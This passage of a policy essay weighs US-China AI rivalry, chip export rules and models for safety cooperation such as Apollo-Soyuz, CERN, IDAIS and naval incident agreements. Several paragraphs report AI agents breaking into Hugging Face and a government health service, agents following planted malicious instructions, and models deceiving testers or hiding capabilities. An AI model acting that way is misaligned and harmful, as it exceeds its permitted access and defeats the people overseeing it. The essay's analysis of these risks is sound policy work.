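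The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked, so a company might rent just under 750 chips at each of many separate sites. This would help more with answering users' requests than with training, because chips used for training must constantly exchange results. To catch hidden customers, the rule requires suppliers and data centres to check who ultimately owns the companies they serve. If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

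The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that file reports. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes a declaration on protecting sensitive technology that Singapore had joined only a day earlier, along with the United States and eight other countries. Singapore's inclusion in the rule suggests that a strategy of keeping a lead with allies also involves policing them.

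The rule may face a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that the bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, and had supported a bill in Congress to extend its authority. The bureau now maintains that its 2023 rule covered such rentals all along. The announcement described the new rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation. Treasury Secretary Bessent was therefore managing the dialogue with Beijing while his department drafted the new restrictions.

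American chip policy is not consistently strict, since Washington allows some sales of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100, to China itself. According to Mint, Bessent said on 20 November that he expected no change in that policy and that China had ordered few of the chips because it was developing its own. His explanation gives some support to critics such as the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who told The Wire China that the controls have failed and that the two countries need a safety agreement instead. The controls also do not directly prevent distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Washington accuses Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale.

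A defender of the controls would reply that they need only slow China down, and that Chinese companies would be further ahead if they could buy chips freely. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. The drawbacks are easier to see. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule, and The Straits Times reported that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to end later in November.

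### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese strategists reason in much the same way, but from a weaker position. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a Center for a New American Security study of PLA writing, found that some officers expected combat to become too fast for humans to follow. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a widening gap between generations of weapons. A PLA planner who believes this has the same reasons as an American planner to adopt AI early, and also wants to catch up because he thinks China is behind.

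A state that is behind also has reason to distrust offers of restraint, because if both sides stop where they are, the leader keeps its lead. Chinese officials made this point about nuclear weapons long before they made it about AI. In 2020 Fu Cong, then the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, said that China would be happy to join American-Russian talks if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

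Chinese state media view AI safety with the same suspicion. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to a column in Jewish World Review. The column also quoted Xi's complaint in July about "overstretching the national security concept". When Amodei argued in a September essay for slowing AI development while keeping US chip controls, the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

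Newspaper editorials are not military doctrine, and a government that wants cheaper access to chips benefits from complaining about containment. But American officials have given some grounds for the suspicion. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be talks on AI if China were leading, and that the United States would put its own practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

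Beijing distrusts Washington, but it is also concerned about the dangers of AI. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's control. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. If so, Beijing has its own reason to want some limits on AI.

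### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Many who want an American lead say they want it partly for safety. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, argues that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first, according to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*. Aschenbrenner had similarly argued that a country with a lead of years could give up some months of it to work on alignment, but a country with a lead of weeks could not.

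Staying ahead leaves time for safety work only if the lead is longer than the work takes. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs nine months to make a dangerous system reliable. It must then either release the system unfinished or let China pass it. It may not know whether its lead is long enough, because it cannot see inside Chinese laboratories and a single theft could wipe out the lead. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, claimed in July that its Kimi K3 model was comparable to the best American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). A company's claim about its own product is weak evidence, but a government deciding whether it can pause without falling behind has to take such claims seriously.

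Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman developed the objection in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They agree with those who want to race that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. From these assumptions they derive three dangers. A state that expects to lose the race may attack before its rival finishes. Developers under pressure to win will neglect safety and may lose control of what they build. If one side wins, the few people in command of the system may hold too much power for democracy to survive.

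Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome but races if it expects the other to race. This differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does best by arming while the other does not.

Whether a state does better by holding back or racing can depend on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. In a simple example, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each state, racing alone 3, a race between both 2, and holding back alone 0. A state that puts the chance of the other's restraint at *p* can expect 4*p* from holding back and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing, so holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If racing alone is instead worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, racing is better for any *p*.

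Supporters of competition can reply that *p* is far below two-thirds when American officials doubt they could verify any agreement. McGuire's policy is meant to change the payoffs instead, because China gains less from racing if it cannot win. But if Beijing sees the same pressure as containment, it may think American restraint is less likely.

They can also drop the assumption that AI will give the leader a decisive advantage. If AI strengthens armies only gradually, a rival has less reason to attack in panic, and much of the trap disappears. The race also becomes much less urgent, because a state can recover from falling a few months behind, including when a limited agreement causes the delay. It is hard to argue both that a small lead will be decisive and that racing for it is reasonably safe.

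Amodei's essays show how one advocate of a lead has responded to this problem. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies use control of chips to gain a clear advantage in AI, turn that advantage into military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported the coalition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he still called a Chinese lead a grave danger and wanted the chip restrictions. But he also warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless developers slowed down, and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

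## The view that civilian institutions should carry AI safety work between rivals

Amodei's call for cooperation with China doesn't specify who would cooperate. Scientists who do no military work are one option. A researcher who studies why models deceive their testers can discuss her results with a Chinese colleague more freely if she has never had access to a weapons programme, because she has no military secrets to give away. If her laboratory publishes its results, both governments can see what the researchers are sharing. The governments also have less reason to cancel the exchange when their armed forces quarrel.

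People who hold this view want safety research to have separate staff, budgets and management from military programmes. Western and Chinese scientists put the idea most directly in the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings. The scientists asked states to make AI safety an area of academic and technical cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities".

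The main precedent comes from space, where American and Soviet engineers docked two spacecraft during the Cold War.

### How the United States made its space agency civilian

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket it had designed to carry nuclear warheads. American rockets also came from missile programmes. The Army and the Air Force each hoped to lead the American response, but President Dwight Eisenhower chose a civilian agency.

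The *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958) put a new agency, NASA, in charge of American space activities but left weapons, military operations and defence research to the Pentagon. The president would decide who ran any activity that both could claim. The act required NASA's head to come from civilian life and the agency to share information about its work as widely as was "practicable and appropriate". It also allowed NASA to cooperate with other countries under the president's guidance.

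The law separated control of the two programmes but let knowledge pass between them. One of its objectives was to give defence agencies any discoveries of military value. Members of the armed forces could work at NASA on loan. A liaison committee with equal numbers from each side, which a serving officer could chair, was to keep both sides fully informed.

An AI institute on this model would have to tell the Pentagon about anything militarily useful that it learned from Chinese colleagues. Those colleagues would know this and choose what to share accordingly. The law did give the United States an agency that could work with foreigners without admitting them to the military programme, which continued separately and included spy satellites.

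### What the engineers exchanged for Apollo-Soyuz

In October 1970 Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's spacecraft centre in Houston, led a delegation to Moscow to discuss a common docking system that would let one country's spacecraft rescue the other's crew. According to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), American diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers had all warned the group that the Soviets would talk endlessly and then refuse to cooperate. Instead, President Richard Nixon and Premier Alexei Kosygin signed an agreement in May 1972 that committed both countries to a joint flight.

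Existing docking systems used a probe on one spacecraft that fitted into a cone on the other, so two craft with probes could not dock. For the joint flight, engineers designed a ring with guide plates that could take either role. Each country built its own version. The two sides had to agree on the contact surfaces, the latches, and the forces each ring had to withstand, but they could design the rest as they liked. The American ring absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulics, for example, and the Soviet ring used gears and electric brakes. This limited how much each side had to disclose about its spacecraft.

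The engineers still exchanged a good deal. Vladimir Syromyatnikov's Soviet team brought documents in English and Russian and a two-fifths-scale model of its docking system, and the two sides signed a joint plan for testing the models (*The Partnership*). Progress was often slow. After a meeting in Houston in July 1972, one American chairman complained in his notes that "translations cannot be trusted" and that the teams had spent much of their time trying to understand each other's jargon (*The Partnership*).

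The two cabins also had different air. Apollo used pure oxygen at about a third of normal pressure, while Soyuz used ordinary air at close to sea-level pressure. A cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo could have suffered decompression sickness, as divers do when they surface too fast. Neither country wanted to redesign its cabin, so NASA built an airlock module to connect them, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz during the visit.

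Some safety questions could not be settled by looking only at the interface between the two spacecraft. NASA wanted to know why three cosmonauts had died on Soyuz 11 in 1971, so the Soviets had to explain the accident to a rival country.

According to NASA, the spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975 and stayed together for nearly two days while the crews carried out five joint experiments.

This success only partly supports the case for civilian institutions, because the Soviet side was civilian mostly in name. NASA's official partner was the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but the engineers who built Soyuz worked for a secret design bureau that had also built ballistic missiles, and the Soviet armed forces ran the launch site. The project needed an institution on each side that could sign documents and meet foreigners, but it didn't need the rival's whole space programme to be civilian.

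It also needed political leaders who wanted it. At a summit in Moscow, Nixon signed the space agreement two days before he signed the first treaties limiting nuclear arms. The easing of tension between the two governments probably explains both. When relations worsened, plans for a further joint mission lapsed, and President Ronald Reagan let the space agreement expire in 1982 after Poland's government imposed martial law. The engineering outlasted the agreement, and in 1995 an American shuttle docked with the Russian station Mir using a system derived from the 1975 design.

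### What the Wolf Amendment removed

In 2011, Congress cut most of NASA's ties with China, although NASA is a civilian agency. Two years earlier, Presidents Barack Obama and Hu Jintao had agreed to begin talks on human spaceflight. Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds NASA, objected because of Chinese espionage, human rights abuses and the PLA's role in China's space programme. He added the restriction to the 2011 spending law, and Congress has kept renewing it.

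The Wolf Amendment bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese-owned companies, or on hosting official Chinese visitors at its sites, unless Congress specifically allows it. Later versions also allow such activities if NASA first certifies to Congress that they will not transfer technology or data that could harm national or economic security, and will not knowingly involve officials whom the United States has linked to human rights abuses. The amendment does not ban multilateral meetings.

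Officials have sometimes applied the restrictions more broadly than the law requires. If they fear breaking a rule on contact with China, they have little to gain from interpreting it leniently. In 2013 NASA's Ames centre in California turned away Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system, and some American astronomers said they would boycott it. Wolf pointed out that his amendment did not cover such a conference, and NASA relented.

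Narrow exchanges about safety have survived. In 2021 NASA and China's space agency exchanged data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars to avoid collisions. In 2023 NASA also certified that NASA-funded researchers could apply to study the rocks China had brought back from the Moon.

It is hard to judge whether the amendment achieved its purpose, because nobody can observe what Chinese engineers would have learned from NASA without it. China completed its own space station in 2022, but it had been planning one since 1992, so the amendment neither prevented the station nor caused it.

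The amendment shows how easily politicians can block cooperation that a civilian structure permits. The congressional subcommittees that fund NASA also fund the American institute for testing AI, and a similar clause could end the institute's contacts with China.

### National institutes for testing AI

The first AI safety institutes were supposed to help scientists in different countries work together. In November 2023 governments at a British summit resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety, and the White House announced an American institute alongside a planned British one, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. China signed the summit's declaration, but it did not belong to the network of institutes that the United States gathered in San Francisco a year later.

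In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would also work with the defence ministry's research laboratory. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI was to test American models and assess foreign adversaries' AI systems, including by looking for hidden ways into them.

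The institutes have changed less than their new names suggest. The American institute set up a task force with the Pentagon and the National Security Agency in November 2024, before it was renamed. The British institute has continued to fund alignment research since its own renaming. But the American institute, now called CAISI, is an awkward partner for Beijing because of its work on Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their tasks.

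China has no single equivalent. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association represents China in discussions abroad but has no power to make Chinese developers submit their models for testing.

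No joint test by CAISI and the Chinese association is publicly known. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September might give them a reason to meet. Triolo told VOA that the channel would need technical staff, who could come from the existing institutes or from new regulators. He added that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November would also suit the institutes, if the two governments choose to involve them.

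Wider scientific cooperation between the United States and China has been uneven. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the second International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence published in February 2026. China backed the report and the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026), a personal newsletter. Brookings' July briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), describes the two governments as moving further apart at that year's official meetings.

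### A shared laboratory on the model of CERN

Some researchers would go beyond linking national institutes and build a single shared laboratory, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Under its 1953 founding convention, CERN "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Several of its founding members had fought one another less than a decade earlier, and Soviet physicists worked with it during the Cold War.

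The phrase "CERN for AI" covers quite different plans. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described a joint project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models to study safety. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed that only one international body be allowed to build the most advanced systems. European politicians have used the phrase for shared computers that would help European researchers and companies compete.

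The first plan is the closest to the argument for civilian institutions, but its authors recognised two difficulties. A separate laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies that have the dangerous models. Those companies might also refuse to hand over their models for fear of theft. A laboratory with Chinese and American staff would increase that fear.

Countries shared CERN's particle accelerators because no single European state could comfortably afford them and the results had no obvious military or commercial use. Frontier AI is harder to share because private investors are already paying for it and both rivals' armed forces want it. A shared laboratory might therefore do better to train its own smaller models, which scientists could use to study deception or test monitoring tools without access to any company's best system. But some dangerous behaviour may appear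 only in the largest models.

CERN's civilian charter did not protect it from politics either. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the member states decided to end cooperation with Russia, and the agreement expired in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access, but CERN kept its agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

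Unofficial meetings are easier to arrange than a shared laboratory. Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University started IDAIS in 2023. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of its first four statements. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders among the signatories of the fifth.

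| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Signatories included |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | The four founders; Dawn Song of Berkeley |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI; registration of large training runs; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety | Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; Zhang Peng, head of the developer Zhipu |
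| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency plans; proof of safety before release; global funds for safety and verification research | Mary Robinson, former president of Ireland; Tang Jie of Zhipu; Sam Bowman of Anthropic |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing; red lines that states can verify; systems designed to be safe from the start | Hinton; Bowman; Zhu Yibo of the Chinese developer StepFun |
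| London, April 2026 | Joint efforts to prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks; legally binding thresholds for testing and delaying models | The four founders |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers about whether it might cross the other lines. The agents that broke into Hugging Face two years later came at least close to crossing the line on cyberattacks, which shows that a statement can do little unless someone enforces it.

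The Venice statement described a "safety case", a quantitative argument that would persuade scientists that a system is safe, much as engineers must justify the design of a reactor. For the most advanced models, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before developers trained the models further or released them.

Earlier statements dealt largely with AI systems that escape human control, but the statement from the London meeting, whose full text Tsinghua University published, concentrated on terrorists, criminals and lone attackers. Its signatories predicted that within a year people with very few resources would gain some cyberattack abilities that only states had possessed. They asked the United States and China in particular to coordinate, and each leading country to build its own capacity to test models.

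This request is more modest than one for a global authority, and it may be easier to grant. Each government can test at home and share warnings about attackers whom both want to stop. It also moves the scientists from the purely academic cooperation they asked for in Venice toward the work of security agencies.

The same circle of scientists met again in Singapore in May 2026. Its steering committee included Bengio, Russell, Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, alongside the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of mostly American developers. The meeting produced the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), which notes that contributors spoke as individuals.

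A consensus among people who accept such invitations does not represent scientific opinion, much less Chinese or American policy. Its value depends on whether anyone in power listens. After the Beijing meeting, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials. The organisers said the officials responded enthusiastically. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported that Hinton discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials in 2025.

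Other unofficial talks may have led to official ones. The Brookings Institution and a centre at Tsinghua have held a dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say these talks helped prepare the governments' 2024 meeting in Geneva. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU), also says that unofficial statements informed official negotiations. Such influence is hard to prove, and the Geneva meeting produced little.

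### Three objections and the replies

Civilian scientists have no authority over armed forces. CAISI could develop an excellent test for AI agents with Chinese colleagues, and the Pentagon could ignore it. Even if the Pentagon required the test, Hegseth's "Barrier Removal Board" could waive it. The law that established NASA let its head take a dispute with the defence secretary to the president. The White House set up the American AI institute without such a law, so the Commerce Department could rename it and change its purpose without a vote in Congress.

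Supporters can reply that a civilian body can be useful without commanding an army. Apollo-Soyuz did not limit missiles, and nobody expected it to. If scientists publish a reliable way to detect that a model is hiding its capabilities, military engineers have their own reasons to use it, since they don't want unreliable weapons either. Whether such knowledge also helps a rival's army is a separate dispute. The reply works for accidents, which both armies want to avoid, but not for dangers that an army knowingly accepts in order to move faster.

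The next objection is that the institutes already work for national security, so they no longer have the separation that the argument requires. A Chinese scientist who explains a weakness in a Chinese model to CAISI is talking to an organisation that searches such models for weaknesses and has links to the Pentagon. Those links do have some benefits, because civilian testers need classified information to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and officials are more likely to act on warnings from people they already trust. A government could also have one team assess foreign models and another meet foreign scientists, which would resemble NASA's arrangement more closely than CAISI does now.

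This view is hardest to apply to Chinese institutions, because under military-civil fusion a civilian scientist who refuses to help the PLA may have little protection. In January 2025 the US government put Zhipu on its export blacklist, accusing it of helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, and its chief scientist had signed the Venice statement. In March 2025 the US government also blacklisted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which belongs to China's safety association.

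American participants have military ties too. Bowman signed the Shanghai statement less than two weeks after the Pentagon announced its contract with his employer, Anthropic. A strict rule against anyone whose organisation works with a military would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

The Soviet precedent suggests judging the work instead of the institution. NASA's engineers knew what passed across the docking interface without knowing everything about the bureau that built Soyuz. AI researchers could similarly limit an exchange to published methods and test models that contain no secrets. Closeness to the state is also an advantage, because a Chinese scientist who briefs the leadership can pass a warning to people foreigners rarely meet. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI, and at a Shanghai conference that July he warned that AI might escape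 control by improving itself, according to Concordia AI.

The analogy is weaker for software, though. An engineer can list every bolt that crosses the edge of a docking ring, but a researcher can take an AI method home and apply it to another model. Civilian AI can also change military competition without any exchange between scientists. SIPRI (2025), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, pointed out that developers who openly release highly capable models could change how countries compete in military AI.

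### Separating commercial models from military systems

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, also wants civilian and military AI kept separate, but not to help rivals cooperate. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the debate about AI and weapons had concentrated on whether models might help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, and had neglected how models were already being used in surveillance and in choosing targets.

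Khlaaf and her colleagues gave two main reasons for keeping commercial models out of military systems. First, developers train these models on huge amounts of internet data, including personal information that may then help an army identify and track people. Second, commercial models create a security problem, because an enemy can plant misleading material online for a developer to collect, or practise attacks on a commercial model before using them against its military version. The researchers concluded that armed forces should insulate their AI from commercial models and personal data.

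If the Pentagon did not use Claude or ChatGPT, civilian cooperation would be easier, because American researchers could discuss those models' weaknesses with Chinese colleagues without revealing flaws in a weapon.

But an army that gives up commercial models and still wants AI has to build its own or pay someone else to. Either choice would be expensive and increase military integration, and the army might have to accept less capable models. Khlaaf and her colleagues could answer that a smaller system, trained on known data for one task, is easier to test than a general chatbot and more suitable for a weapon. Hegseth has instead demanded the newest commercial models, so American safety researchers and American forces will often work with the same systems.

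## The view that the armed forces themselves should agree on safeguards

If American forces use the same models as civilian researchers, a civilian agreement on safety may miss the uses most likely to start a war. Only the navy that owns a robotic ship can say how the ship will react to a foreign destroyer, and only that navy's commanders can change the reaction. People who want defence institutions to lead therefore want agreement on safeguards to begin with the officers who control the weapons.

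Those officers do not have to trust each other to agree on safeguards. No admiral wants a machine to start a war he did not choose, and a promise about how his forces will behave at close quarters reveals few secrets. David Edelman, who takes part in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI, told Brookings in July 2026 that "mutual anxiety" about AI's effect on national security unites the two countries. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, a 2026 roundtable, argues that psychology and organisational behaviour will affect nuclear risk more than the technology itself. If so, it makes sense to work on how armed forces communicate.

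### What Washington and Moscow agreed

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its coded messages for Moscow to a runner from a telegraph company. Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled that his staff could only pray for prompt delivery, according to Lawfare. That December, the United States circulated a working paper on how accident, miscalculation or failed communication might lead to war. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) recounts that the working paper led to the June 1963 agreement on a direct line between Washington and Moscow.

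The hotline was a teleprinter link. Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the other, so neither had to rely on live interpretation during a dispute. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and operators tested the line every hour.

The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, when Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson sent carrier aircraft to investigate and told Moscow over the line that this was their only purpose. Without that message, Soviet officers, whose Egyptian and Syrian allies were fighting Israel, would have had to guess why American warplanes were flying towards the war.

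A hotline helps after an alarming event, but the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to make such events rarer. American and Soviet warships had spent years shadowing each other, and in May 1967 Soviet ships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* twice in two days. Under the agreement, captains had to follow the international rules for avoiding collisions, keep clear of the other navy's formations, and use flags, lights and sounds to show what they were about to do. They could not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships to simulate an attack, or shine searchlights at the bridge. Pilots could not practise attacks on the other navy's ships or perform aerobatics over them.

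Officers from the two navies met once a year to review the incidents each side had recorded. Between meetings, they sent complaints through naval attachés at the embassies. This kept most disputes among sailors, who could discuss a captain's seamanship without making it a question of national honour. The reviews continued after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979.

The agreement did not limit the number of ships, close off any part of the sea or set a minimum distance. Serious incidents became less common, though relations between the two governments had also improved. Either government could still order its captains to break the rules. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea because Moscow objected to the ships passing through waters it claimed.

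The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle routine messages such as advance notice of a missile test. Staff use the link every day, so they know it works and recognise a normal message. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. Elmgren and Koh write in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), that the American director is a diplomat and the deputy is a senior officer, traditionally from the Air Force. In 2013 the two governments extended the link to cyber incidents, which is the closest precedent for AI.

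### Rules of the road for machines

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted these models in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security. They were concerned about machines replacing the people who meet at a disputed border. A human captain understands an order such as "defend our claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous boat follows its programming, even in a situation its designers did not foresee. Afterwards, the other side cannot tell whether the government that sent the boat wanted it to act as it did.

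Their main proposal is an "international autonomous incidents agreement", in which states would write rules for how their autonomous craft behave near each other's forces, especially at sea and in the air. They would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas and let officers ask questions, possibly over a hotline. They might also mark autonomous craft with paint, lights or radio signals, and keep them out of some places, such as a demilitarised zone or an airliner's flight path.

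Software is hard to inspect, which is a serious problem for arms control, but anyone nearby can watch what a machine does. If the rules require an uncrewed boat to stay 500 metres from a crewed warship, the warship's radar can measure the distance without anyone handing over code.

Horowitz and Scharre would like rules that each side has its own reasons to obey. For example, a state could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them first. If every state did the same, and the ships could reliably recognise an attack, no ship would start a fight. But if a sensor mistakes a flare for a missile, the ship will fire on an opponent that has not attacked, and the opponent's ship will fire back.

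The rules also have to hold during a war or as one approaches. CNAS notes that the law before the First World War required warships to stop a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this risked destruction, so the rule collapsed. A rule that makes drones wait for human approval could fail for the same reason if waiting makes them more likely to be shot down.

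Markings can mislead, because a state can lie about how autonomous a craft is and many craft switch between modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a foreign captain is unlikely to understand one better by looking at a coloured light. Closed areas are most needed in disputed waters, but states would also find them hardest to agree on there, because a government that keeps its drones out may seem to give up its claim.

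Little research has been done on these ideas. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore whether the agreement was feasible. One participant at a workshop on the subject guessed that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems that day than in all the time before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) later applied the approach to uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific, where American and Chinese forces meet most often.

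### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Some Chinese experts hold similar views. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, wrote in February 2020 in favour of confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and used the 1972 agreement as his example.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026. It has produced parallel glossaries of AI terms and agreement on the importance of human control over nuclear decisions, according to Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*. The glossaries matter because two governments cannot keep a promise about "autonomous" weapons if they use the word for different machines. Members of both delegations also wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which considers how to rank the risks of crises that AI might cause.

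The Chinese side's latest collection of essays, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), appeared in June. In it, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a channel with a deliberately small task. Its staff would establish whether an anomaly was "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to resolve the crisis or decide who was to blame. An incident is spoofed if someone has faked its origin, for instance so that an attack on a Chinese port seems to come from California. Qi also thinks the two countries might one day share some of their practices for testing military AI.

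Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the same collection, is more cautious. He advises the two governments to build on the principles they already share and not to rush into substantive military dialogues. He sees more room for cooperation in civilian fields. So not everyone who has spent years discussing military AI with Americans believes the armed forces should lead.

### Declarations without the main rivals

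Governments have also tried to write general principles for military AI. The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023 and revised it that November. Under the declaration, which is not legally binding, armed forces should test AI systems throughout their working lives, train the people who use them, and have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. Operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not.

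The declaration creates no hotline or inspections, and each state judges for itself whether it complies. A commentary listed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* warned that the declaration could "easily die on the vine" unless the United States worked to promote it.

The Hague meeting was also the first in a series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, supported its closing document. More than 60 endorsed the next one, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, the United States did not endorse the document either. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, called this the first REAIM document without the support of either power and doubted whether there would be another summit.

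Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day. The number later rose to 45, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. France, Britain and Pakistan are the only nuclear-armed states on the list.

The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and robust testing. They also encouraged states to share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", an exception that allows a state to share nothing. Dawn described some governments as uncomfortable with the text, although it was not binding. According to The Sun (Malaysia), the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that Russia and China were "moving very fast" and that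 this made both military AI and its responsible use more urgent.

The two declarations may help allies agree on standards, but they do little for relations between the United States and China, because China accepted neither and the United States rejected the more recent one. That leaves supporters of military safeguards with narrower arrangements between the two rivals, such as a channel for communicating about incidents.

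### An AI agent in a hospital network

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the field lacks concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. In one hypothetical case, an AI agent that an American company is testing gets onto the internet, breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu and locks the staff out of patient records. Nobody in Washington ordered this or knows about it. A channel would have to deal with cases like this.

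Parts of the case have already happened. During a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

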